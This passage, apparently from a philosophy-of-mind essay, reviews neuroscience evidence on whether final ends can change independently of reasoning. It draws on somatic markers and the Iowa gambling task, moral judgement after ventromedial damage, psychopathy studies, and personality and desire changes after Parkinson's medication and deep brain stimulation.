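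One case can mislead, especially one that reached a specialist because it was unusual. Damasio reports that all twelve patients he had studied with similar damage showed the same combination of flat emotion and poor decisions. That makes coincidence unlikely, but it doesn't show that flat emotion causes poor decisions.

### Somatic markers and the gambling task

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out badly, a person has an emotional reaction, including changes in the heart, gut and skin. The brain learns to link that bodily state with the kind of situation that caused it. The next time she considers a similar option, the ventromedial cortex brings back the bodily state, or a representation of it elsewhere in the brain, before she has worked through the costs and benefits. A bad feeling discourages her from choosing the option and a good one encourages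 her, even if she doesn't notice the feeling. On this account, Elliot could list options because that takes only knowledge and logic, but no bodily signal marked any of them as better or worse.

To test patients like him, Damasio's group at the University of Iowa designed a card game, now known as the Iowa gambling task. The player starts with $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards from four decks. Every card in two of the decks pays $100, but every ten cards from either deck also carry $1,250 in penalties, for a net loss of $250. Cards in the other two decks pay only $50, but every ten carry $250 in penalties, for a net gain of $250. The experimenters don't tell the player how the decks differ or how long the game will last.

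In an experiment the Iowa group published in 1997, healthy players gradually moved to the $50 decks. Their skin also began to conduct electricity slightly better, a sign of emotional arousal, just before they drew from a bad deck. The group thought that both changes began before the players could say which decks were bad. Patients with ventromedial damage showed no such arousal in advance and kept choosing the bad decks, including several patients who could explain which decks were bad.

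Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players had known more than the original questions revealed. Those questions covered only what players knew about the game and how they felt about it. Maia and McClelland had 20 students rate each deck and estimate its winnings and losses after the first 20 cards and every ten cards after that. Another 20 students answered the original questions. Students who chose well could nearly always explain why their choice was good when asked the detailed questions, and they identified the best decks more reliably than they chose them. Unconscious bodily signals might still have helped, but the results can be explained without them.

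Maia and McClelland also suggested that the patients might have trouble unlearning the habit of choosing the bad decks, which look good at first. In one of these decks, the first nine cards each pay $100 with no losses, so a player is $900 ahead before the tenth card costs $1,250. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation by rearranging the cards so that the bad decks had no early advantage. In that version, the patients did about as well as healthy players.

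In their reply, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, said that the hypothesis had never depended on players' ignorance. It says that emotional signals assist thinking, whatever the player consciously knows. They argued that abandoning a habit itself requires a signal to stop, which may well be emotional. They also pointed out that patients do leave a bad deck after a loss, just as healthy players do, but go back to it sooner and more often. And they said that the main evidence for the hypothesis came from patients' lives and their missing reactions to emotional pictures, with the card game as further support. (Dunn and Lawrence, in a critical review, describe the evidence as largely based on the card game.)

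Maia and McClelland (2005) granted that the hypothesis might be true, but said that no existing evidence required it. The ventromedial region connects directly to the striatum, a deeper structure that helps to select actions, so a signal to change course need not travel through the body. The region also contains nearly a dozen distinct areas, and a tumour or haemorrhage usually damages several at once. Bodily arousal and the ability to change course could therefore both fail without one failure causing the other.

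The evidence on the card game favors the critics. Messimeris and colleagues find that other kinds of brain damage also lead to poor scores, which are hard to interpret anyway, while many studies have found that ventromedial damage impairs the updating of learned values. But both sides accept that a person can know which option serves her goal, say so, and still take the other one, and this matters more for an enhanced agent. Working out how to reach a goal and acting on the answer are separate abilities, and an intelligence test measures only the first. An enhancement that improved Ana's ability to work out what to do could leave her about as likely as before to do it.

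Bechara and colleagues acknowledge that in certain tasks, patients without normal emotional reactions decide better than healthy people. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage* reports such a case. It compared 33 healthy people with 16 patients who had damage on one side of the inner frontal lobe and one rare patient, MJ, with damage on both sides. They learned which of two options was likelier to win and then bet on the result. Their previous bet was irrelevant to the next one, but it influenced the patients less than the healthy people. MJ also bet more strategically than healthy people did, although his personality had been disturbed since the haemorrhage that caused his injury. So the idea that people reason better with less emotion has some support when a task is short and someone else has set the goal. It fails for patients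 like Elliot, who have to keep to a goal for months.

### Sacrificing one person and refusing two dollars

Two studies from 2007 seem at first to conflict. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) gave 50 short scenarios to six patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage, twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people. Eighteen scenarios had no moral content. Eleven involved an "impersonal" action, such as diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one, and 21 involved a more upsetting "personal" action, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

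The groups differed only on the 13 personal scenarios that healthy people found hard. On those 13, such as smothering one's baby to save a number of people, the odds that a patient would say yes were 4.7 times those for a healthy person. If healthy people said yes 20% of the time, patients would say yes about 54% of the time. On the other eight personal scenarios, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of looking after it, every patient said no.

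In the other study, *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage* (2007), Koenigs and Tranel had patients play the responder in the ultimatum game, where refusing an offer leaves both players with nothing. Each patient received offers from 22 different proposers, each splitting $10. The patients refused offers of $3, $2 and $1 more often than the comparison groups did.

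| | Moral dilemmas | Ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Koenigs and colleagues | Koenigs and Tranel |
| Task | 50 imagined scenarios | 22 offers from different proposers |
| Whose interests were at stake | Imaginary other people's | The patient's own |
| How the patients differed | More willing to harm one person to save several | More likely to refuse $3 or less |
| A purely instrumental agent whose goal is the total good | Would agree to the harm | Would depend on who needs the money |
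| A purely instrumental agent whose goal is its own money | Would have no reason to care either way | Would accept every offer |

The refusals don't look like a calculation about money, because each offer came from a new proposer and turning down $2 couldn't lead to a better offer next time. Koenigs and colleagues explain both results by the patients' emotions, which are usually blunted, especially compassion, shame and guilt, although the patients can lose their temper when someone frustrates them directly. The dilemmas ask for concern about imaginary strangers, which the patients mostly lack, and a mean offer provokes anger that they control poorly. *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment* adds that a healthy person is also annoyed by a mean offer but calms down by reconsidering it as free money, which the damage may prevent patients from doing.

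*Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt* models a player's satisfaction as the money she gets, minus *a* times the amount by which the other player is ahead, minus *g* times the amount by which she is ahead herself. The weight *a* stands for envy and *g* for guilt. If someone offers her $1 out of $10, accepting is worth 1 − 8*a* and refusing is worth 0, so she refuses when *a* is above one eighth. She refuses $3 only when *a* is above three quarters. If she is ahead and gives away a dollar, she loses $1 but narrows the gap by $2, so giving is worthwhile only if *g* is above one half.

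A player who cared only about money would have both weights at zero. Six patients with ventromedial damage played several games of this kind, and their choices, when fitted to the model, showed that they were unusually insensitive to guilt. Their predictions of what other people would do were normal. Their low *g* makes them look purely self-interested when they are ahead, but their refusals in the ultimatum game require a fairly high *a*, which means they kept another feeling that interferes with self-interest.

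The patients' answers to the dilemmas are a better candidate for instrumental reasoning, since saying yes means accepting one person's death in order to save others. Koenigs and colleagues think the patients still know the ordinary rules, including those in favour of saving more lives and against harming people, but more often follow the first because they lack a strong feeling against the act. That would make them somewhat like Elster's benevolent donor. But they all refused to abandon the baby, so they don't value people only as means to their own convenience, or at least don't say they do.

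Kahane and Shackel (2008) object that the experimenters sorted the scenarios by how upsetting people found them and how quickly people agreed, but never checked whether a utilitarian would say yes. A later result seems to strengthen the objection. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a systematic review, includes a study of 13 people with a form of frontotemporal dementia that changes behaviour and personality. They gave more "utilitarian" answers than 19 healthy people did on *low-conflict* dilemmas. If those dilemmas resembled the one about the unwanted baby, saying yes would be callous and produce no greater good. The two groups of patients probably differ only in degree, since this dementia spreads well beyond the ventromedial region.

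Even the idea that reason took over once emotion was gone is doubtful. The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene proposed that emotion makes people refuse to push someone off the bridge, while deliberate reasoning leads them to push. According to *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of that theory, the six patients' damage extended to an area that Greene had linked with deliberate reasoning. If he was right about the area, the damage should have made the patients less utilitarian.

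Dilemmas are also a small part of moral life. *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) combined brain-imaging studies and found that people use the medial prefrontal cortex both for dilemmas and for judging plain wrongdoing. Brain scans can't show that the region is necessary for either, but lesion studies can. In one of the newest, *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* (Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues, 2025), the patients had trouble learning how to benefit someone else. A person with that difficulty could be unhelpful without having decided that other people don't matter.

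Intelligence seems to offer little protection against these losses. The six patients studied by Koenigs and colleagues had IQs from 84 to 143. A clinical psychologist rated each patient's empathy, embarrassment and guilt from interviews and relatives' reports, and the patient with an IQ of 143 received the worst possible rating on all three. The patient with the mildest loss had an IQ of 106. Six patients are too few to establish a trend, but if reasoning were enough to restore concern for others, the patient with an IQ of 143 could presumably have restored hers. If an accident removed Ana's feeling for her father, her new powers probably wouldn't bring it back.

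### Patients who start almost nothing

In 1984 the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described three patients who did almost nothing on their own, unlike Elliot, who did too many things and finished few of them. The three had recovered from poisoning of the brain, one of them after a wasp sting. All had damage on both sides of the brain to the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures, and mainly to the part called the globus pallidus. They could move normally or nearly so, and their intellectual abilities were normal. Left alone, they would sit or lie for hours without doing anything and without being bored, but they could do a task when someone else gave it to them.

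Laplane called this inertia a loss of psychic self-activation. In 1989 he and his colleagues described eight patients with damage to the basal ganglia who showed the same inertia with their intellect preserved. Some also had rituals, such as counting in their heads, which started without prompting but weren't what one would expect of a person pursuing a goal.

These patients still seemed to register how much a reward was worth, but a larger reward did not make them try harder. Liane Schmidt and colleagues tested thirteen patients with a handgrip in *Disconnecting force from money* (2008). When the experimenters asked for a particular force, the patients squeezed about as hard as a comparison group with Parkinson's disease, whose brains are short of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation. In another version, squeezing harder won more money, and the sum at stake changed from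 one trial to the next. The patients' skin showed the usual arousal when the sum was large, but they squeezed no harder for it.

Messimeris and colleagues compare this with damage to the ventromedial cortex, which only moderately reduces the extra effort people make for larger rewards. Damage to the deeper structures eliminates that extra effort. The two conditions therefore seem to disrupt different steps. Elliot struggled to decide which option to value most, while Laplane's patients could apparently value something and still not start acting on it.

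The location of the damage doesn't fully determine its effects, however. Brazzelli, Colombo and colleagues, in *Spared and impaired cognitive abilities after bilateral frontal damage*, describe a woman, PG, whose frontal lobes and parts of whose temporal lobes were badly damaged by a viral infection. She swung between impulsiveness and apathy. The only things she did on her own initiative were eat, with an increased appetite, and play games. Some people fear that enhancement would leave agents with a similarly short list of ends, but PG's list was short because she had lost her other motives, not because she had become more calculating.

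Arguments about imagined agents assume that an agent with a goal will act on it. A paperclip maximiser does so because its designers define it that way. These patients suggest that the human brain uses partly separate machinery to represent a goal, judge whether it is worthwhile, find the means and start acting. Better reasoning would improve how a person finds the means and perhaps how they judge the goal. If enhancement changed how many goals Ana pursued, an effect on the machinery that starts action would explain the change at least as well as any conclusion she had reached.

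### The psychopath as a cool calculator

Damage early in life tends to have worse moral effects than damage in adulthood. According to *The neurobiology of moral sense*, people who injure the ventromedial region before age 16 can become severely antisocial and don't respond to correction. Damasio describes a man whose frontal lobes were damaged around birth. He was polite and not stupid, but he stole, never kept a job and never became attached to a partner. Perhaps Elliot went on giving decent answers because he had learned the rules while he could still feel that they mattered.

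This makes psychopathy an important comparison, since it too begins early, and usually without obvious injury. Researchers mostly identify it with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, on which an interviewer scores twenty traits from 0 to 2. Some of the traits fit a purely instrumental reasoner, such as charm, manipulativeness, shallow emotion and a lack of remorse. Others don't, including impulsiveness, irresponsibility and a lack of realistic long-term goals. A researcher who selects people with this checklist and then finds that they plan badly has partly found what she selected for. But the combination predates the checklist. Hervey Cleckley, whose *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) shaped the modern idea of the psychopath, had already listed good intelligence alongside poor judgement and a failure to follow any life plan.

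Psychopathic people seem to know the moral rules. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders in the Netherlands, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people. The psychopathic offenders' judgements followed the same pattern as those of the other two groups. All three groups thought it worse to harm someone by direct physical contact than at a distance, even when either would save more lives. Cima and colleagues conclude that psychopathic offenders understand right and wrong but don't care about it.

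Fourteen people are too few to rule out a modest difference. Koenigs and three colleagues found one in 2012 when they divided psychopathic prisoners by anxiety level. The less anxious ones, whom many researchers regard as the purer type, were more willing than other prisoners to endorse personal harms. A 2018 meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld found that psychopathy was only weakly related to unusual moral judgements. Prisoners also have an obvious reason to give respectable answers. Still, psychopathic prisoners' answers differ far more from their own past conduct than from other people's answers. The Kantian prediction in Ana's case was that a better reasoner would discover more of what morality requires. Psychopathic people show that this discovery may do little to change how someone acts if they aren't already disposed to care.

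The evidence that psychopathic people calculate coolly comes mainly from studies of violence. Woodworth and Porter (2002), in *In cold blood*, reviewed the files of 125 people convicted of homicide. They classed 93% of the killings by psychopathic offenders as instrumental, meaning that the killer was after something such as money, compared with 48% of the killings by other offenders. But an instrumental killing can still be a bad plan. All of these offenders had been caught, and the classification doesn't measure whether what they were after was worth years in prison.

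Results from economic games are similarly mixed. Mokros and colleagues found in 2008 that psychopathic offenders defected more than healthy people in a prisoner's dilemma and won more as a result. But Koenigs, Kruepke and Newman (2010), in *Economic decision-making in psychopathy*, found that less anxious psychopathic prisoners refused more unfair offers in the ultimatum game than non-psychopathic prisoners did, a pattern resembling that of patients with ventromedial damage. The less anxious group had only six people, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, even people who care little about others will give up money to spite someone who has slighted them.

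In a card game that Joseph Newman and colleagues described in 1987, the chance of losing on each card rose from 10% to 100% as play went on, so a sensible player would stop partway through. Psychopathic prisoners played longer than others and lost more. They did much better when the game made them wait five seconds after each card and look at their recent results. They could evidently understand the odds, but they planned poorly because they weren't in the habit of stopping to consider them. A cognitive enhancement that made such a person pause might make him a more successful criminal without changing what he wanted.

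Psychopaths are also not brilliant, contrary to the popular picture. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems*, combined 143 studies and found a correlation of about −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy. Intelligence therefore accounts for about half of 1% of the variation in psychopathy scores. More intelligent people score slightly lower on average, which is the opposite of what we would expect if intelligence reduced concern for others.

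In the terms used for Ana, many psychopathic people have something close to the purely instrumental attitude but are noticeably short of instrumental skill. That makes it hard to believe that the skill turns into the attitude. Prison samples may be biased, since callous people who plan well are less likely to be imprisoned. Some of them may be running companies or cheating their relatives undetected, and they would fit the picture of the cool calculator much better than anyone in these studies. But this kind of callousness usually appears in childhood, so clever people who have it usually didn't stop caring about others because they became clever.

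## Patients whose medication or brain implant changed what they wanted

Damasio's and Laplane's patients lost feelings or drive, whereas treatment for Parkinson's disease sometimes gives people a strong new desire without making them cleverer. The disease destroys cells that supply the brain's movement circuits with dopamine, which leaves people slow, stiff and shaky. Doctors treat it with levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or with dopamine agonists, which act on the same receptors as dopamine. Agonists also stimulate pathways involved in reward. Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira (2026), in *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson’s disease*, link this effect to compulsive gambling, sex, shopping and binge eating.

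### How often the drugs produce compulsions

In a study published in 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues interviewed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, they chose patients at random from those attending scheduled appointments. MDedge, a medical news site, had already reported the results when they were presented at a conference.

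| Compulsion | Patients taking an agonist | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| At least one of these | 17% | 7% |

Of the patients taking an agonist, 17% had a compulsion, compared with 7% of the others, so their odds of having one were about 2.7 times as high. The four rates in the agonist column add up to nearly 21%, which is more than 17%, so some patients must have had more than one compulsion.

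Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found almost the same gap in Luxembourg, where 15.4% of 253 patients taking agonists had impulse control disorders, compared with 6.9% of 217 others. A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, found them in 12.7% of 613 patients and 1.6% of people without Parkinson's.

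Other estimates are much higher. *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson's disease* reports that between 26.5% and 29.3% of patients in the two-year ICARUS study had a compulsion at any one time. In a European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, about 45% of patients reported at least one such behaviour, but the survey also counted excessive hobbies and overuse of Parkinson's medication. *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021) gives a range of 2.6% to 34.8% across studies. Comparing patients on and off agonists is more useful than any single rate, because both groups in a study answer the same questions.

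Doctors don't assign agonists at random, so the patients who take them could differ in other ways. For example, doctors often prefer agonists for younger patients, who are more likely to develop compulsions. But age at diagnosis made little difference in Luxembourg, and in the patients whom Binck and colleagues followed for two years, compulsions became more common among those taking agonists. In the Spanish study, the risk rose with the dose. *Progress of non‐motor symptoms in early‐onset Parkinson's disease* reports that lowering the dose of dopamine drugs usually helps control the compulsions.

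The risk also seems to depend on the drug. *Impulse control and related behavioral disorders (ICRD) in Idiopathic Parkinson's Disease* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a Hong Kong study, found a lower risk of these disorders with bromocriptine than with two other agonists, pramipexole and ropinirole. Since all these patients had Parkinson's, the disease alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

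Still, most people who take agonists don't develop a compulsion. In the Spanish study, those who did were more likely to have had an impulsive personality before they fell ill. The drugs probably strengthen tendencies some people already have, though a patient with a slight liking for cards may experience the stronger urge as a new desire.

### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish liking, the pleasure a reward gives, from "wanting", a pull towards a reward or a cue that signals one, such as the lights of a slot machine. They write "wanting" in quotation marks and also call it incentive salience. According to *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice*, they distinguish it from wanting in the ordinary sense, which involves a goal that a person could state. The strength of the pull depends on what someone has learned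 about the cue and on the current state of her dopamine system.

The evidence comes partly from animals. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, raising dopamine makes rats run more eagerly towards sweet food and eat more of it, but doesn't reliably change their pleasure reactions when they taste it. Altered dopamine receptors made mice less willing to work for a reward, but their pleasure reactions were also normal. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* describes how people with an addiction may feel an intense pull towards a drug long after it has stopped giving them pleasure, even though they recognise the harm it does.

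Suppose Tom, a retired accountant, starts playing slot machines after he begins taking an agonist. He appears to want money, but he can work out that if the machine keeps 10% of what he bets, betting £2,000 will cost him about £200. By Hume's test, if he wanted to gamble only for the money, he would lose interest once he realised this. He keeps playing, so gambling isn't just a means to money for him. He may also hide his losses from his wife by spreading them over several accounts. His instrumental reasoning works as well as before, but it now serves an end that came from his pills.

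Tom's wife might think he has become a purely instrumental agent who treats her as an obstacle. But his desire to gamble came from the pills. No argument persuaded him to value gambling above his marriage, so nobody could talk him out of the desire by correcting a belief about what gambling leads to. More intelligence would help him only if it gave him better ways to resist, such as handing his bank cards to his wife.

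Whether Tom's gambling is a final end depends on how strictly we use the term. He wants it for its own sake, but he may not think it is worth wanting. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* quotes Berridge and Robinson as saying that "wanting" need not have a conscious goal. Tom might feel drawn to every slot machine he passes without having adopted gambling as an aim. If he starts planning his week around gambling, it becomes much more natural to call it a final end.

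Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, doubts that there is a deep split between wanting and liking. On his theory, genes or learning specify certain things as rewards, and this explains both why an animal works for a reward and what it feels on getting it. He treats incentive salience as learned approach towards cues, which can influence actions that have a goal. On this view, Tom's pills might be strengthening his response to cues without giving him a new goal. The two theories would describe his first visit to the casino differently, but on both, dopamine can change a person's conduct without changing his reasoning.

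*Does Addiction Have A Subject?* reports that Berridge also thinks abstract and cultural rewards use the same brain systems as food, sex and drugs. If he is right, an intervention that acted on dopamine could affect how strongly Ana felt drawn to mathematics, or to visiting her father's care home on a Sunday. Some stimulants that healthy people take to help them study act on dopamine.

### Too much drive and too little

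When drugs no longer control the symptoms well enough, surgeons may offer deep brain stimulation, in which they implant electrodes in the brain and connect them to a pulse generator, usually under the collarbone. A clinician can then adjust the strength, duration and frequency of the pulses, or switch them off. In Parkinson's disease, the usual target is the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. The movement circuit in this part of the brain runs close to circuits involved in planning, emotion and self-control. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, explain that current meant for the movement circuit could spread to the others.

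Deep brain stimulation can make some patients impulsive or even manic and others apathetic. Sremic, Krsek and Baticic (2025), in *Deep Brain Stimulation*, report that depression generally improves after stimulation, but apathy may increase.

Changes in medication make it harder to tell what caused either effect. When stimulation works, doctors can cut the dose of dopamine drugs. This may end a compulsion, but apathy has also followed such cuts. If Tom had the operation and then stopped gambling, stopped seeing his friends and sat at home all day, the cause could be the electrodes, the lower dose, or the disease itself. Wilt and colleagues cite estimates that 17% to 70% of people with Parkinson's have apathy.

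*Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (Pham, Solbakk and colleagues, 2015) assessed 40 patients in Oslo before surgery and after three months of stimulation. Patients completed a questionnaire on seven dimensions of temperament and character, and some also completed one on four aspects of impulsive behaviour. Close relatives answered the second questionnaire about the patient. A third measured moodiness, worry and the tendency to give socially acceptable answers. Many forms were missing or incomplete, so each comparison covers fewer than 40 people.

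| Scale | Who answered | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 31 patients | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.006 |
| Self-transcendence | 31 patients | 3.9 | 3.1 | 0.024 |
| Cooperativeness | 31 patients | 21.5 | 20.6 | 0.108 |
| Reward dependence | 31 patients | 9.7 | 9.1 | 0.125 |
| Novelty seeking | 31 patients | 9.3 | 8.8 | 0.382 |
| Lack of premeditation | 20 patients | 22.2 | 23.5 | 0.229 |
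| Lack of premeditation | 17 relatives | 20.8 | 24.5 | 0.027 |

Pham and colleagues conclude that brain stimulation is associated with greater impulsivity, and that relatives seem to notice it more than patients do. Patients reported less persistence, meaning they gave up more easily when frustrated or tired, and scored lower on self-transcendence, which covers self-forgetfulness and spirituality. Relatives reported that patients thought less before acting.

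The evidence for this is modest. Pham and colleagues made 17 comparisons, and three had p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05, where about one would be expected by chance. None would pass the strictest common correction for multiple comparisons, which requires a p-value below about 0.003 in this case. Novelty seeking, which includes impulsiveness, didn't rise. Patients' and relatives' ratings didn't differ significantly, so the evidence that relatives saw more is only suggestive.

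For the question about Ana, the most relevant scales are cooperativeness, which includes empathy and conscience, and reward dependence, which includes attachment to others. Both fell slightly, but the drops could easily be due to chance. There was no sign that patients had come to see other people mainly as means to an end.

The study had no comparison group of patients who continued on drugs alone, so the disease could have caused some of the changes. The average dose of dopamine drugs also fell by nearly half, from 1,217 to 636 mg a day, and the number of patients taking an agonist fell from 37 to 18. Pham and colleagues argue that the drugs are therefore unlikely to have caused the greater impulsivity, since they would expect a lower dose to reduce it. That argument doesn't apply to the drop in persistence, because a lower dose might well make someone give up sooner.

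Patients can also become more impulsive without acquiring new ends. Pham and colleagues cite an experiment in which stimulation interfered with patients' normal tendency to slow down when a choice was difficult. People who choose too quickly can act against ends they still have.

### Mania or a bed

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after surgeons implanted electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had an inflated idea of his importance and ran up serious debts. A mood stabiliser didn't help, and he was no longer competent to decide about his treatment.

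When doctors adjusted the stimulator, his mood, insight and judgement returned to normal, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he couldn't leave his bed. Doctors could find no setting that controlled both the mania and the Parkinson's symptoms. Looking back on the case, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) explain that the margin between relieving his symptoms and causing mania had narrowed as his disease progressed.

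He could live in a nursing home, clear-headed but severely disabled, or on a long-stay psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and manage everyday tasks reasonably well. When the stimulation was off, his doctors considered him competent to decide, so they asked him then. He chose the psychiatric ward, so they had him legally committed.

His choice resembles Gandhi's choice about the pill, because he knew that accepting would change what he wanted. He may have reasoned like the realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model, judging by his present values that being able to move was worth the mania. If so, living on a locked ward would have partly protected those values, because the staff could stop him from running up more debts. Alexander's Gandhi takes a similar precaution when he gives his possessions to a friend before taking the pills. But the man had also felt euphoric under stimulation.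 If he chose the ward because he would feel wonderful there, he was closer to the hedonistic agent, which judges a future by how satisfied it will be when it gets there.

Sremic and colleagues suggest that if he had been able to control the stimulator himself, he might have kept turning it up to feel better, with increasingly reckless results. They describe this as a conflict between local autonomy, which concerns a single decision, and global autonomy, the ability to pursue one's goals over a long period. He could have wanted each increase at that moment even though it made it harder to do anything else he cared about.

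Mania affected the man's judgement as well as his desires, so his case is weaker evidence than a compulsion like Tom's for the claim that ends can change while reasoning stays intact. His case is also unusual. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two patients who became mildly manic without realising it. Their families reported the harmful behaviour, and doctors ended it by adjusting the stimulation.

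Sometimes the current is only part of the cause. The review *Underlying Neurobiology and Clinical Correlates of Mania Status* (2012) found that mania was most consistently linked to electrodes placed towards the lower, inner part of the target. But *Persistence of mania after cessation of stimulation following subthalamic deep brain stimulation* (2018) describes a case in which the mania continued after the stimulation stopped. Small injuries from the surgery may also cause such mood changes.

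### How common these changes are

Philosophers have written a great deal about cases like the Dutch man's. In *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) argue that this attention has made personality change after stimulation seem better established than it is. They searched more than 1,535 articles for evidence. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) report that only 12.5% of the first-hand studies provided significant evidence of a link, and that the relevant studies had no control groups. In a later reply to critics, Gilbert and colleagues warn that unfounded claims could frighten patients away from a treatment that would help them.

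Gilbert and colleagues also suggest that some changes come from recovery itself. People who have been ill for years may find it hard to adjust to being well, a problem known as the burden of normality. Suppose a woman who has depended on her husband for ten years regains her independence and leaves him. The stimulation might have changed how she felt about him. Or she might have wanted to leave for years and only now be able to live alone, in which case her final ends are the same and only her options have changed.

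Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues agree that changes are relatively rare, but they doubt that ordinary trials could separate these explanations. Researchers can compare the same patient with the stimulator on and off. If her personality changes but her symptoms don't improve, the stimulation is probably causing the change directly. If her symptoms improve and her personality stays the same, recovery evidently doesn't have to change personality. But symptoms and personality often change together, and then researchers can't tell from the comparison which explanation is right. They would need a control group who had recovered equally well by some other means, and few such people exist because stimulation is usually a last resort.

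They also argue that the cause of the change matters less than the change itself, since a patient needs help either way. That seems right for her doctors, but the cause matters a great deal to the question of whether final ends can change without reasoning. The woman who leaves her husband because she can finally live alone is reasoning from ends she already had.

Wilt and colleagues sort the evidence by three layers of personality: broad traits, such as extraversion; goals, values and attitudes; and the story a person tells about her own life. Most studies measured traits, and most found no change or mixed results. For instance, two other studies that measured persistence did not find the decline seen in Oslo. Only one study of traits was a randomised trial. The evidence was more consistent that patients felt better able to pursue their goals in work, leisure and relationships.

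Final ends belong to the second layer, which few researchers have studied. Ana could stop visiting her father and still score the same for extraversion and conscientiousness, if she was now just as conscientious about her work. Opposite changes can also cancel out in an average. If three patients in a group of 40 became driven and three became apathetic, the group's average drive might not change.

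Sremic and colleagues cite a study in which 22% of patients and 44% of caregivers noticed changes in the patient's mood or personality, although standard scales didn't always detect them. Relatives might notice changes that patients miss, but they might also mistake effects of the disease for effects of the operation. Patients welcome many of the changes they report. Some say they feel more like their former selves, which suggests that the illness had changed them and the treatment partly reversed that change.

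Personality change after brain stimulation may be uncommon, and its causes are hard to separate. But a few clear cases are enough to show that treatment can change a person's final ends, and drug-induced compulsions provide them. These compulsions appear after patients start a drug, become more likely at higher doses, and usually ease when the dose is reduced. It would be hard to explain this pattern by saying that arguments had changed the patients' minds.

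These patients' reasoning isn't always intact. Some research suggests that patients with certain frontal-lobe problems are more likely to develop compulsions, and brain stimulation often makes people slower at producing words on request. Neither seems enough to explain why someone would develop a passion for gambling in particular. Either one desire becomes strong enough to crowd out the rest or all of them weaken, and in both cases the person often gets worse at looking after her long-term interests. These changes don't look like a general move towards calculation.

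### Whether the new desires are the patient's own

Patients sometimes say they have become a different person. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, points out that such claims usually concern what he calls narrative identity, the values, desires and experiences that make someone who she is, and rarely mean that one person has ceased to exist and another has replaced her. Philosophers also ask whether a person's new desires are authentic, meaning that they express her true self.

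One answer is that desires are authentic if the person endorses them on reflection. Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope objected that this does little to help someone who doesn't know which of her desires are really hers, because her reflection might not be authentic either. The objection is especially serious if a treatment changes how a person evaluates her desires, since she may then sincerely endorse whatever the treatment has made her want.

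Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, try to meet this objection by looking at a person's values over time. On their account, to value something is to believe there is reason to pursue it, and the true self consists of the values and rational beliefs that fit together. A new value is authentic if it belongs to this system and the person can understand the change in light of values she already had.

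Their example is Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in *A Christmas Carol*. The ghosts show him that he will die alone and despised, which he already thought would be bad, so he has a reason of his own to become generous. They compare this change to rebuilding a raft at sea, where a sailor can replace any plank but has to stand on the others while he does it. This is close to Williams's view that deliberation can lead to new ends if it starts from existing ones.

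They also distinguish traits from values. A 70-year-old man became hypersexual after stimulation, but once the urge had passed, he was dismayed that he couldn't control it. The trait was inauthentic, but his values were unchanged, so he could still judge whether better movement was worth the unwanted urges. Apathy can be more troubling because it may weaken a patient's values. If a patient says he is happy to continue treatment because he no longer cares about its effects, his doctors can learn much less from that preference about what he would otherwise have wanted.

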